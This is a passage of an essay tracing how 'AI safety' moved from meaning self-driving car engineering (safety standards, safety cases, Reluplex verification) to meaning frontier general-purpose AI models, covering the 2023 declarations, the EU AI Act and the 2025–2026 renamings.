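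The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium was a more technical group. The Auto Channel published its founding announcement, *SAE International, Ford, General Motors and Toyota Announce Formation of Consortium* (2019), in April. SAE International is the engineering society that defines the usual levels of driving automation. At Level 4 a car does all the driving within set limits, such as one city in good weather, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could. The consortium planned guidance on sharing data, testing safely and dealing with other road users. The term "artificial intelligence" appears once in the announcement, in a paragraph at the end about Toyota's research institute. According to Motional, a self-driving company that joined later, the consortium went on to publish recommendations on subjects such as training test drivers and dealing with the emergency services.

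Three months after the consortium's launch, eleven companies published a much longer document, *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019). The companies were Aptiv, Audi, Baidu, BMW, Continental, Daimler, FCA US, HERE, Infineon, Intel and Volkswagen (HERE, *"Safety First for Automated Driving" (SaFAD) white paper*, 2019). The document derives its advice from twelve principles. For instance, a driver must be able to tell at any moment whether the car is driving itself, and a car whose driver ignores a request to take over must bring itself to a state of minimal risk.

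Their overall goal was a "positive risk balance", a term they took from a German ethics commission, meaning that the cars should do less harm than the average human driver under the same conditions. They were more respectful of human drivers than Strickland had been, quoting the same 94 per cent but also German figures implying one crash of any kind every 300,000 kilometres, or about two in a driving lifetime. They accepted that a car might do slightly worse than people in some rare situations if it did better overall. That is a defensible rule for a regulator, but someone killed in one of those situations might have survived with a human at the wheel. In HERE's interview *How the automotive industry is putting safety first for automated driving*, a co-author set a higher standard, saying the cars should be at least twice as safe as those driven by people.

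The writers, who included Jack Weast of Intel, knew that their cars contained a great deal of AI. Weast worked with Koopman on the limits of Mobileye's model. An appendix explains how to use deep neural networks (DNNs) in parts of a car that affect safety, but the list of abbreviations includes "DNN" and not "AI".

| Body | Usual name for the subject | Where AI appears |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Driving Coalition, 2017 testimony | self-driving vehicles | nowhere |
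| PAVE, launch statement | automated vehicles | "AI safety" never used |
| Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, founding announcement | autonomous vehicle safety | once, in a description of a member |
| Eleven companies, *Safety First* | safety of automated driving | as "deep neural networks", mainly in an appendix |

Carmakers had good reasons to avoid the phrase "AI safety". They are responsible for the whole vehicle, including the brakes and seat belts, and the neural network is only one part of it. They also had their own, decades-older vocabulary. This rules out the idea that the car industry itself made "AI safety" a name for its work, though outsiders may still have associated the phrase with cars.

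Wood and colleagues also defined safety differently from later AI companies. They left misuse out of their document because its focus was safety, and they treated deliberate attackers as a matter of security. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, which leading AI developers formed in 2023, treats misuse as a central part of safety.

### What the standards require

Car engineers already had a standard for one kind of failure. ISO 26262 covers *functional safety*, which concerns malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. In *Overview of Emerging Safety Standards*, his slides for General Motors, Ramesh (2024) described the standard's subject as safety under random hardware failures and systematic faults. Engineers list the hazards a malfunction could cause and grade each by how severe the injuries would be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. Higher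 grades bring stricter requirements for design and testing.

A neural network can cause an accident without malfunctioning. ISO/PAS 21448, published in 2019, therefore deals with the *safety of the intended functionality*. It gives engineers guidance on finding situations in which every part works as designed but the design is not good enough, and on reducing the number of dangerous situations that nobody has yet thought of.

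UL 4600, an American standard from 2020 whose main author was Koopman, applies to vehicles with no human driver to fall back on. It requires a safety case for the whole system and lists at length what the case must address. It does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a design.

The three standards address different parts of a case like that of the car that mistook a white trailer for bright sky. ISO 26262 would cover the failure if the camera had broken. ISO/PAS 21448 would cover it if the camera and classifier were working normally but couldn't tell white paint from sky. UL 4600 would require the company to explain in advance, with evidence, why it believed that neither problem would make the car unacceptably dangerous.

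None of the three has AI in its title. The international standards body ISO later published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which does and deals mainly with machine learning. Guidance on applying it from the British standards body BSI, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), works through an "AI safety lifecycle" for a car's object detector. Road-vehicle engineers thus used the phrase "AI safety" in their guidance well after the years when it supposedly meant their work. Some other engineers used it sooner or more readily. The German transport-safety network SafeTRANS cited an American group called the Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety, which was mapping what engineers know about the assurance and robustness of autonomous systems.

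### York and the safety case

The University of York had long specialised in safety cases. Its Assuring Autonomy International Programme began in 2018 with £12 million from the university and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity with roots in ship inspection. The programme aimed to work out how companies and regulators could justify confidence in robots and autonomous systems. Its applications included road vehicles, health care and shipping. York's researchers used the term "autonomy" in the programme's name, though they were working on much the same problem as engineers elsewhere who spoke of AI safety.

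A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. For a system that detects pedestrians, it might go like this:

1. The top claim is that the car is acceptably safe on a given set of city streets.
2. This depends partly on a narrower claim, that the car notices people near a crossing early enough to stop.
3. That in turn requires the detector to find them at a stated distance, by day and at night, with no more than a stated rate of misses.
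4. The evidence includes test results, but also an account of how the engineers chose the training images and why these represent the people who use those streets.
5. The case must then explain what happens when the detector fails anyway, for example that a radar independent of the camera triggers the brakes.

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. The method covers the component's safety requirements, data, training and deployment.

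A safety case can combine crash statistics, proofs and engineering judgement, none of which would be enough alone. However, companies usually write their own safety cases, and a persuasive writer can make a poor argument look complete. The lists in UL 4600 partly address this by making it harder to omit an awkward subject. A case also covers only the conditions it describes. Lanyi and Syguda (2019), two Continental engineers, stressed in their presentation *Safety First for Automated Driving* that a complete case for a real product depends heavily on where and when the product will operate.

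Uber had a particular reason to take up safety cases after its test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. When its self-driving division joined the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, the consortium published a statement in which the company said it wanted to build on its own "Safety Case Framework" with the other members.

### Stanford and formal verification

Stanford researchers used the disputed phrase in naming the Stanford Center for AI Safety. (It is separate from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks.) In an early prospectus for companies, the Stanford center gave its mission as developing rigorous techniques for building "safe and trustworthy AI systems" and establishing confidence in them. The prospectus listed manufacturing, transportation, aerospace and health care as fields where AI was becoming important. Companies could join for $100,000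 a year, or for $300,000 if they wanted a say in the research agenda.

The list of topics began with formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a given range, followed by safe exploration, fairness and explanation. It did not include superintelligence. The centre used the unqualified term "AI safety" in its engineering sense, but its definition covered more than cars, and the best-known joint work of three of its four professors involved aircraft.

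*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 small networks could do the same job in under 3 megabytes. Each network took five numbers describing the two aircraft's speeds, directions and distance apart, and scored five possible instructions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side.

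Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for a network, because its inputs vary continuously and a dangerous input may lie between any two tested ones. RAND objected to proof by mileage on statistical grounds, but a large number of successful trials is similarly limited here as evidence of safety.

A network of this kind is hard to reason about because of its *ReLU* nodes. Each receives a number $x$ and passes on $\max(0,x)$, so it is either "on" and transmits the number unchanged, or "off" and transmits zero. If someone fixes which nodes are on, the rest of the network is ordinary linear arithmetic. But with 300 such nodes there are $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. Reluplex avoids trying most of them:

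1. It writes the network as linear equations and represents each ReLU node by two variables, one for the number going in and one for the number coming out.
2. It adds the opposite of the property. To prove that the network never gives a certain instruction, it searches for an input that makes the network give it.
3. It looks for values that fit the linear equations, using the simplex method, a standard technique from the 1940s. At this stage it lets the two variables of a node disagree.
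4. It repairs the disagreements one at a time. Only when the same node has needed repair five times does it split the search into two cases, one with the node on and the other with it off.
5. If it finds values that satisfy everything, these are a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

A tiny network shows why so few splits are needed. Suppose it takes one input $x$ and outputs $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$, and we want to prove that inputs between 0 and 1 never give an output above 1. The solver assumes that the output is, say, at least 1.1. Since $x$ is not negative, the second node must be off, so the output is $x$. But $x$ is at most 1, which contradicts the assumption without splitting into cases. If $x$ could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the solver might have to consider positive and negative inputs separately. In the real networks,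 splitting on about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the others.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours each. The best of the five answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds for any one. They then tried ten more demanding properties:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" always scores well when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | proved for 41 networks; ran out of time on 4 |
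| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option in similar conditions | proved for 1 network; false for 35 |
| The network never says "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two properties) | proved for all 42 networks tested on each |
| Six checks of particular situations, on one network each | 4 proved; 1 false; 1 ran out of time |

The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tended to repeat their previous instruction and sometimes advised a turn only for that reason. The false result among the six single-network checks was a real discrepancy with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining.

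The 41 successful proofs of the first property took about 110 hours of computing in total. The networks had 300 nodes, which made them roughly ten times the size of the largest verified before, but still tiny compared with a network that processes camera images. The program also rounded its numbers, and its safeguards against rounding errors increased confidence in a proof but did not guarantee that it was correct.

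A more basic limit is also that engineers can't ask a solver to prove that a car will always recognise a pedestrian, because they have no formula for "there is a pedestrian in this picture". They can write one for "directly ahead" when they already know an aircraft's position. Katz and colleagues proved properties of the networks' advice, but left it to future work to show that an aircraft following that advice would avoid a collision. Mobileye's proof had a similar gap, since it assumed that the car knew where everything was.

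Even so, the method started a line of research that continues. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, which engineers commonly use for images. The original paper also brought the two senses of "AI safety" a little closer. Katz and colleagues could prove that no small change to a particular input would alter the network's advice, whereas the researchers who doctored the stop signs were trying to alter a network's output. For one of five inputs, Katz's team found a harmful change of size 0.05 and proved that there was none of size 0.025. Intel paid for part of the research, and the abstract does not contain the words "AI safety".

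Clark Barrett, a co-author of the paper and a director of the Stanford centre, later described existential risk as "one of the aspects of AI safety we care about" in the Future of Life Institute's profile *Clark Barrett*. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) lists sponsors including Ford and the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, as well as the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. Self-driving cars are still the opening example under "Autonomous & Safety-Critical Systems", but the centre now has a separate research area for large language models.

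### Teaching a car what people want

Before she came to Stanford, Dorsa Sadigh, the fourth of the centre's original professors, had studied how a self-driving car's actions affect human drivers. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), she and colleagues at Berkeley described how a car that treats other drivers as moving obstacles to avoid can wait a very long time to change lanes. Their simulated car instead learned from human driving what drivers seem to want, and predicted how a driver would respond to each of its moves. It could then edge into a lane so that the person behind slowed down, a manoeuvre nobody had programmed.

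The car inferred a person's goals from their behaviour, which is also how many alignment researchers hoped to give machines human values. But people's behaviour does not always show what they want a machine to do, and few people can demonstrate a perfect emergency swerve. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Anca Dragan, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia therefore asked people to choose the better of two short simulated drives.

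They assumed that a person's opinion of a drive $\xi$ is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as speed, position in the lane and distance from other cars:

$$R(\xi)=w\cdot\Phi(\xi)$$

Here $\Phi(\xi)$ is the list of features and $w$ the unknown list of weights. If someone prefers drive A to drive B, then probably

$$w\cdot\big(\Phi(\xi_A)-\Phi(\xi_B)\big)>0.$$

Suppose A scores 2 points better than B for speed and 1 point worse for distance from other cars. A person who chooses A must give speed more than half the weight of distance. Each answer rules out some possible weights, or at least makes them less likely, since people sometimes choose carelessly. The program designs the next pair of drives so that either answer will rule out as much as possible. In simulation, this method found the right weights faster than asking about random pairs, and people in a laboratory study used it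 to teach a car their preferences.

Driving suited this research because a simulated car obeys simple physics, other drivers make the problem interesting, and almost anyone can say which of two drives they prefer. These reasons had little to do with accidents. The same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues, including Amodei, used similar comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that played video games. Developers later adapted the approach to chatbots.

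The two senses of safety can still conflict within the same car. An impatient passenger may prefer to follow the car in front at half the safe distance. A system that learned this preference perfectly would be aligned with its passenger, but it would be at fault under Mobileye's rules if it hit the car in front.

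## How the usual meaning changed after 2019

The car industry helped found two organisations for automated driving in early 2019, and that July eleven companies published a guide to making it safe. That February, OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, had announced a program that wrote convincing prose, but declined to release it in full. Over the next four years, programs of this kind largely replaced self-driving cars in what officials wrote about AI safety. Readers can date this change by asking the same questions as for the federal reports of 2016, about examples, unqualified uses, word counts and recommendations.

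### Language models arrive while cars run late

GPT-2 was a language model, a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. OpenAI published a small version in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, in November. It said it delayed the full release because people might misuse the model, for example to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online or send spam. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and many researchers thought it had exaggerated the danger from the start.

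A language model can write a false news story without malfunctioning. It does what its user wants, and the harm comes later, when somebody believes the story. The carmakers' guide had left out misuse. OpenAI's remedy also differed from the car industry's. A carmaker tries to show that a car is safe on certain roads, but nobody could list all the uses of GPT-2, so OpenAI restricted who could have it. This was an early case of the frontier sense of AI safety, which means managing severe risks, including misuse, from the most capable general-purpose models. In 2019, though, almost nobody outside the field had used such a model, and spam would hardly have counted as a severe risk.

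Meanwhile, driverless cars kept missing their deadlines:

| Forecast | Year of forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson of Google hoped that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence | 2015 | Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area |
| Ford promised driverless cars in large numbers for ride services by 2021 | 2016 | Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the developer they both funded, in October 2022 |
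| General Motors planned a large robotaxi service for 2019 | 2017 | Its subsidiary Cruise postponed the service in July 2019 |
| Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis within about a year | 2019 | Tesla had none in service at the end of 2020 |

Uber also gave up and sold its self-driving division in December 2020. Four years after the Pittsburgh workshop, driverless cars were still unfamiliar to most people.

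Language models improved faster than their critics expected. In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Its researchers discussed the model's wider effects under the headings of misuse, bias and energy use. This time OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and gave customers access over the internet, so that it could cut off anyone who misused the model.

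Dario Amodei, who had presented *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in Pittsburgh, left OpenAI with several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. That May they introduced it as an "AI safety and research company", without the qualifier "long-term" that officials had used in the 2016 federal research plan when they meant anything like alignment. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre that had described the Barcelona workshop's papers as AI safety, led the company's $124 million first investment round.

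A description by outsiders is better evidence than a company's description of itself. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), which appeared the same month, uses "AI Safety", capitalized, as the name of a "nascent research community" that formed around the fear of AI endangering humans and society. The paper traces this fear partly to the old idea of a technological singularity and partly to the recent spread of machine learning into critical infrastructure. That infrastructure could include transport, but the danger the paper describes is that AI research will advance beyond its makers' control. The field had regular workshops at the large machine-learning conferences but no conference of its own yet. So at least some academics outside the alignment community were using the term in that community's sense eighteen months before ChatGPT.

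### The documents of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five weeks after the news that Argo AI was closing. By early February 2023, ChatGPT had more than 100 million users. Carnegie Mellon's organisers had needed readers to imagine a car in roadworks on a rainy night, but people writing about AI in 2023 could assume that many readers had tried the technology themselves.

Four texts from that year show what writers did with this new audience.

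| Month | Text | Dangers or comparisons | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Open letter from the Future of Life Institute | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control over civilisation | Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| May | Statement from the Center for AI Safety | Pandemics and nuclear war | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
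| July | Announcement of the Frontier Model Forum by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Models more capable than any then in existence | Joint safety research and shared good practice |
| November | Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries and the European Union | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation | Study the risks together and build national policies on the results |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla was still promising driverless cars, signed an open letter that month asking for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. In May, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

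The column of dangers does not include cars, and no one proposed the remedies familiar from road safety, such as more test miles or a recall. Counting words is less useful here because the texts are short. The May statement has 22 words and mentions neither "safety" nor any vehicle. However, the organisation that published it had "AI Safety" in its name and evidently expected readers to connect AI safety with extinction.

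Google and Microsoft helped found both the Partnership on AI, which identified dangerous systems by where people used them, and the Frontier Model Forum, which later identified them by their capabilities. A car's software can be much less capable than general-purpose AI and still kill someone, so the new definition excluded cars without anyone having to decide that they were safe.

Governments adopted much the same definition at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Their Bletchley Declaration said that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still quotes that phrase to explain its choice of subject. The declaration defined the frontier as "highly capable general-purpose AI models, including foundation models", that match or exceed the most advanced models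 of the day, along with some narrow systems with harmful capabilities at that level. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. The governments named intentional misuse and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" as sources of substantial risk. The declaration mentions transport once, in a list of the parts of daily life where AI was already in use.

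A serious accident had just given the delegates a reason to say more about cars. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, eight days before the summit opened. The summit's declaration on AI safety didn't mention the accident, which would have been odd if the delegates had still thought of AI safety mainly as the safety of self-driving cars. But the omission was partly because the British government had settled the summit's scope weeks earlier.

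The word "particular" also implies other safety risks beyond the frontier. In 2023 the organisers still had to tell people which kind they meant. BCS, the British computing society, reported that technology professionals wanted ethics to be a priority at the summit. But when Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute the week of the summit, they used the unqualified term for bodies that would mainly test advanced models. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce, while the highway safety agency in the Department of Transportation remained responsible for car safety.

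Missy Cummings, an engineer who had recently advised the highway safety agency, argued in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023) that driverless cars still offered lessons about AI, and that people who wanted to regulate language models should study the cars first. She wrote that removing the driver replaces human driving errors with human coding errors. She also argued that both technologies guess what comes next from patterns in data, without understanding the situation as a person does. She had to justify the comparison, whereas officials in 2016 had used the car as an example without explaining why.

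### Vehicles in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the final text became law in 2024. Descriptions of what it does about cars seem to conflict. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research and regulation, reports that the proposal's annex placed autonomous driving in the high-risk category. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) tells developers that the Act as such does not apply to autonomous cars. Both are roughly right, because the Act classifies a car's AI as high-risk and then leaves nearly all the resulting duties to other laws:

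1. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and that law requires an independent body to check it.
2. High-risk systems normally have to meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. These cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
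3. Annex I has two sections. Section A lists laws on products such as toys and lifts, whose makers must meet those requirements directly. Section B lists laws on cars, aircraft, trains, ships and tractors.
4. For Section B products, Article 2(2) disapplies almost everything except the classification rule, the articles that amend the older laws, and a clause on reviewing the Act.
5. Two of those amendments concern the regulations on approving motor vehicles. When the Commission writes detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles, it must take the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 into account.

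The Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly to a camera system that is sold to detect people and stop lift doors from closing on them. If a company sells the same system to stop a car at a crossing, the requirements apply only through vehicle rules, in whatever form the Commission gives them. The Commission must "take into account" the requirements, a fairly weak instruction that lets it adapt them but not ignore them.

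*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) explains that the specific requirements for automated driving come from delegated and implementing acts, which are technical rules the Commission adopts under powers in the main legislation. The Commission had already adopted one for fully automated vehicles in 2022. That regulation suggests an indicative target for manufacturers of no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. This rate is one tenth of Mobileye's estimate for human drivers, but 100 times higher than the company's own target.

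Legislators already had detailed vehicle law that could absorb the new requirements, and a second system of approval would have helped nobody, so the exemption is not evidence that they thought driverless cars harmless. They had no comparable law for general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for these models, but member states and the European Parliament added a chapter on them during the negotiations. Under the final Act, a model is presumed to have especially powerful capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The law uses the amount of computation as a rough substitute because nobody can yet measure a chatbot's risk as a death rate per hour.

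### "Safety", "security" and "Super Intelligence"

In 2025 Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" from the names they had given their AI institutes in 2023. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, with instructions to study "demonstrable risks" of much the same kinds.

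*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as preventing unintended harm, from immediate failures to existential dangers, and security as protecting against deliberate harm. Carmakers had long used the words in roughly that way. The institutes' work had never fitted the distinction neatly, because they examined both misuse and loss of control. Their new names reflected political priorities more than a change of subject, and neither name led them to work on cars.

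The term "AI safety" remained in use elsewhere. Japan and South Korea kept their AI Safety Institutes, and the renamed British institute provided the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of general-purpose AI's capabilities. In it, Bengio and colleagues discuss criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs and threats to people's ability to make their own choices.

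*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which followed a meeting in May 2026, has the clearest statement about cars. It limits its subject to general-purpose AI and adds, "Narrow systems such as self-driving cars are therefore out of scope." The equivalent passage in the 2025 edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, has the same limit but does not mention cars. More than 100 people contributed to the 2026 edition, including two from the Partnership on AI.

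That sentence may exclude cars by name because some readers would expect to find them, which would mean that cars were still part of what "AI safety" brought to mind in 2026. It may also mention cars only because they are the best-known narrow system. Either way, researchers were now telling readers that AI safety, as they used the term, was not about cars, whereas in 2016 officials had to remind readers that autonomy was about more than cars.

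The distinction between narrow and general systems may not last long. Bengio and colleagues count models that produce robotic actions as general-purpose, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists robotics and navigation systems among its examples. Waymo's researchers have built an experimental driving model on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. If a company used such a model to drive a car, the car would still be a narrow product, but both documents would cover the model.

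The American government has meanwhile changed its term for the "AI" in "AI safety". On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies to letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, and does not change existing laws or regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The new term covers everything the old legal definition did, namely any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments in pursuit of objectives set by people. Self-driving cars and spam filters both fit that definition. Two months earlier, the Singapore document had reserved "superintelligence" for AI that could do any cognitive work far better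 than people can.

On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The commitments are voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes them as covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Three of the six companies have close links with self-driving cars. Google's parent company owns Waymo, Nvidia sells computers for automated driving, and Musk runs both xAI and Tesla. Yet the controls apply to frontier models, according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

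Both of those headlines use the word "safety", although the accord's title does not. Hiscott and Hendrycks also described the contents as AI safety practices. Headline writers have no room to explain a term, so they rely on its default meaning, the one they expect readers to supply themselves. By 2026 they could apply "safety" to audits of general-purpose models and expect readers to understand.

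Vehicle regulators have mostly kept their own terms, at least in the titles of their rules. The American highway safety agency's 2021 order on reporting crashes, a national programme it proposed in January 2025 and the European regulation of 2022 all refer to "automated driving systems". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires such vehicles to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. Engineers are less consistent, and the 2025 survey of automated vehicles has "AI Safety Assurance" in its title.

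The phrase "AI safety" has become awkward even for regulators who wanted to use it. The federal order covers the highway safety agency, whose officials should now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that California has told its own agencies to keep the old name. Those agencies include the department that suspended Cruise's permits. The two authorities responsible for driverless cars in San Francisco therefore have opposite instructions about what to call the technology, though they can usually avoid the problem by writing about vehicles.

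### Five explanations

Several changes between 2019 and 2023 could each explain why "AI safety" came to suggest general-purpose models. Each explanation implies a different date for the shift, so they can be tested.

The meaning may have changed because language models became the AI that people encountered. If so, the change should have come suddenly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and affected officials and the public more than researchers. The documents of 2023 and the late addition of general-purpose models to the EU AI Act fit this explanation well, but Anthropic and some outside academics were already using "AI safety" in the newer way in 2021. ChatGPT's popularity also explains why the warnings had such a large audience better than it explains their content. Most people who used ChatGPT in its first months encountered invented facts and machine-written homework, and neither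 would lead many of them to think of nuclear war.

If cars faded from discussions of AI safety because driverless cars arrived late, they should have faded gradually as the deadlines passed, roughly from 2019 to 2021. That timing is plausible but a little late, since officials who summarised comments on the federal research plan from late 2018 had already given cars no special place. A bigger difficulty is that the cars did eventually arrive. Waymo's cars now have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and passengers in several cities can see how they drive. Cars should therefore have regained some of their old place in these discussions, but in 2026 the Singapore group excluded them by name. They did not regain it after the Cruise accident either.

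Vehicles also had their own regulators and vocabulary, so we would expect people who worked on cars to rarely say "AI safety" at any date. This is largely true of the industry bodies and the regulators' titles. The explanation also accounts for Article 2(2) of the EU AI Act. But it can't explain why the usual meaning changed, since the American highway safety agency was as well established in 2016 as in 2023, and some vehicle engineers even took up the phrase. It does show why the term was easy to take over, since carmakers lost nothing when others used it for something else.

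A fourth possibility is that funders and organisations built a field of alignment research and spread its vocabulary. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Ahmed and colleagues, examines how they did this. The researchers observed online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, according to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). The community they described has roots in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and in longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. The community's influence came partly from close networks and shared jargon. According to the same summary, a fairly small group had an outsized effect on policy, and such a group risks thinking too much alike.

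This explanation predicts slow growth from the mid-2010s involving the same people and institutions, and the same names do recur. The Future of Life Institute held an "AI Safety Conference" in Puerto Rico before it published the pause letter, and Amodei went from the Pittsburgh workshop to Anthropic and then the Frontier Model Forum. By 2023 these people already had research agendas and a name for their subject to offer a government that suddenly wanted both.

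The AI safety field had money and meetings for years before any government set up an AI Safety Institute. In 2016, MIRI was pleased with a few paragraphs in a federal report. The field's growth can't account for the speed of events in 2023. Nor could it keep governments using the word "safety", which the two most prominent institutes dropped from their names within twenty months. Ahmed and colleagues' close study of the community is useful for learning how it organised itself, but it can't establish how far the community changed what other people meant by "AI safety".

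Finally, cars may have been the default meaning only in some circles, which would leave less change to explain. The earlier evidence supports much of this. Machine-learning researchers used a cleaning robot as their example, carmakers avoided the phrase, and several respondents to the White House in 2016 thought the public already pictured runaway machines. But this doesn't explain the change among officials. The 2016 federal policy report used "AI safety" as its own term for an engineering discipline and did not suggest that it was mainly about frontier models. Seven years later, American officials gave the same unqualified name to an institute for testing advanced models. Official usage had changed, even if the earlier meaning had never been limited to cars.

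Most of this official change came from the alignment field, which supplied the meaning, and ChatGPT, which prompted governments to act. Without the field, governments would probably still have held meetings about ChatGPT, but they might have discussed fraud, copyright and schools under some other name. "AI safety" might have remained a specialist term with several senses if ChatGPT had not appeared. The delays to driverless cars probably mattered less. They kept a competing example of AI out of people's daily lives at the time, but people would have noticed ChatGPT anyway.

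### Did the term become too narrow?

Some people objected to the new usage as soon as governments took it up. In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson noted that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They considered the prevailing technical agenda inadequate even for the dangers of advanced AI, because getting a model to follow instructions would not determine whose instructions it should follow or who would bear the harm when things went wrong. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it.

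*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which cites their editorial, makes a related complaint about research, since much published work on AI safety deals with practical faults in present systems and has little to do with extinction. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) goes further and defends a broad "Safety Conception", under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. It contrasts this with an "Engineering Conception", which treats AI safety as a technical branch of safety engineering and so excludes some projects that reduce harm in other ways. Under the broad definition, Waymo's crash record and a chatbot's advice about weapons are both matters of AI safety.

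Defenders of the narrower usage can answer that a term covering every harm from every kind of AI is not much help in organising research. Bengio and colleagues deliberately dropped the previous edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the 2026 report. They argued that policymakers have the hardest decisions to make where scientific understanding is thinnest, and that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, were already considering the broader effects. The report's senior advisers included Nelson, Thomas Dietterich, who had spoken in Pittsburgh, and John McDermid of York, a specialist in safety engineering. Their role doesn't prove that they agreed with the scope, but it makes it harder to describe the report as the work of an insular group.

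The frontier sense is narrower than the engineering sense only in the kinds of system it covers, and it includes more kinds of harm. The Pittsburgh speakers talked about almost any machine that might fail dangerously, while the Bletchley governments talked about a few models that might do damage even when they worked perfectly.

The reply is strongest for cars, which are still subject to regulation, technical standards, crash reporting and the courts even if "AI safety" excludes them. Probably no one is in more danger on the road because the *International AI Safety Report* leaves cars out. The reply is weaker for people refused a loan or a job by a biased system. Discrimination laws apply, but these people may never learn that a machine made the decision, and no agency investigates every refusal as police investigate a fatal crash. A place on the official agenda may matter a good deal for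 harms like these, and Lazar and Nelson had reason to worry about losing it.
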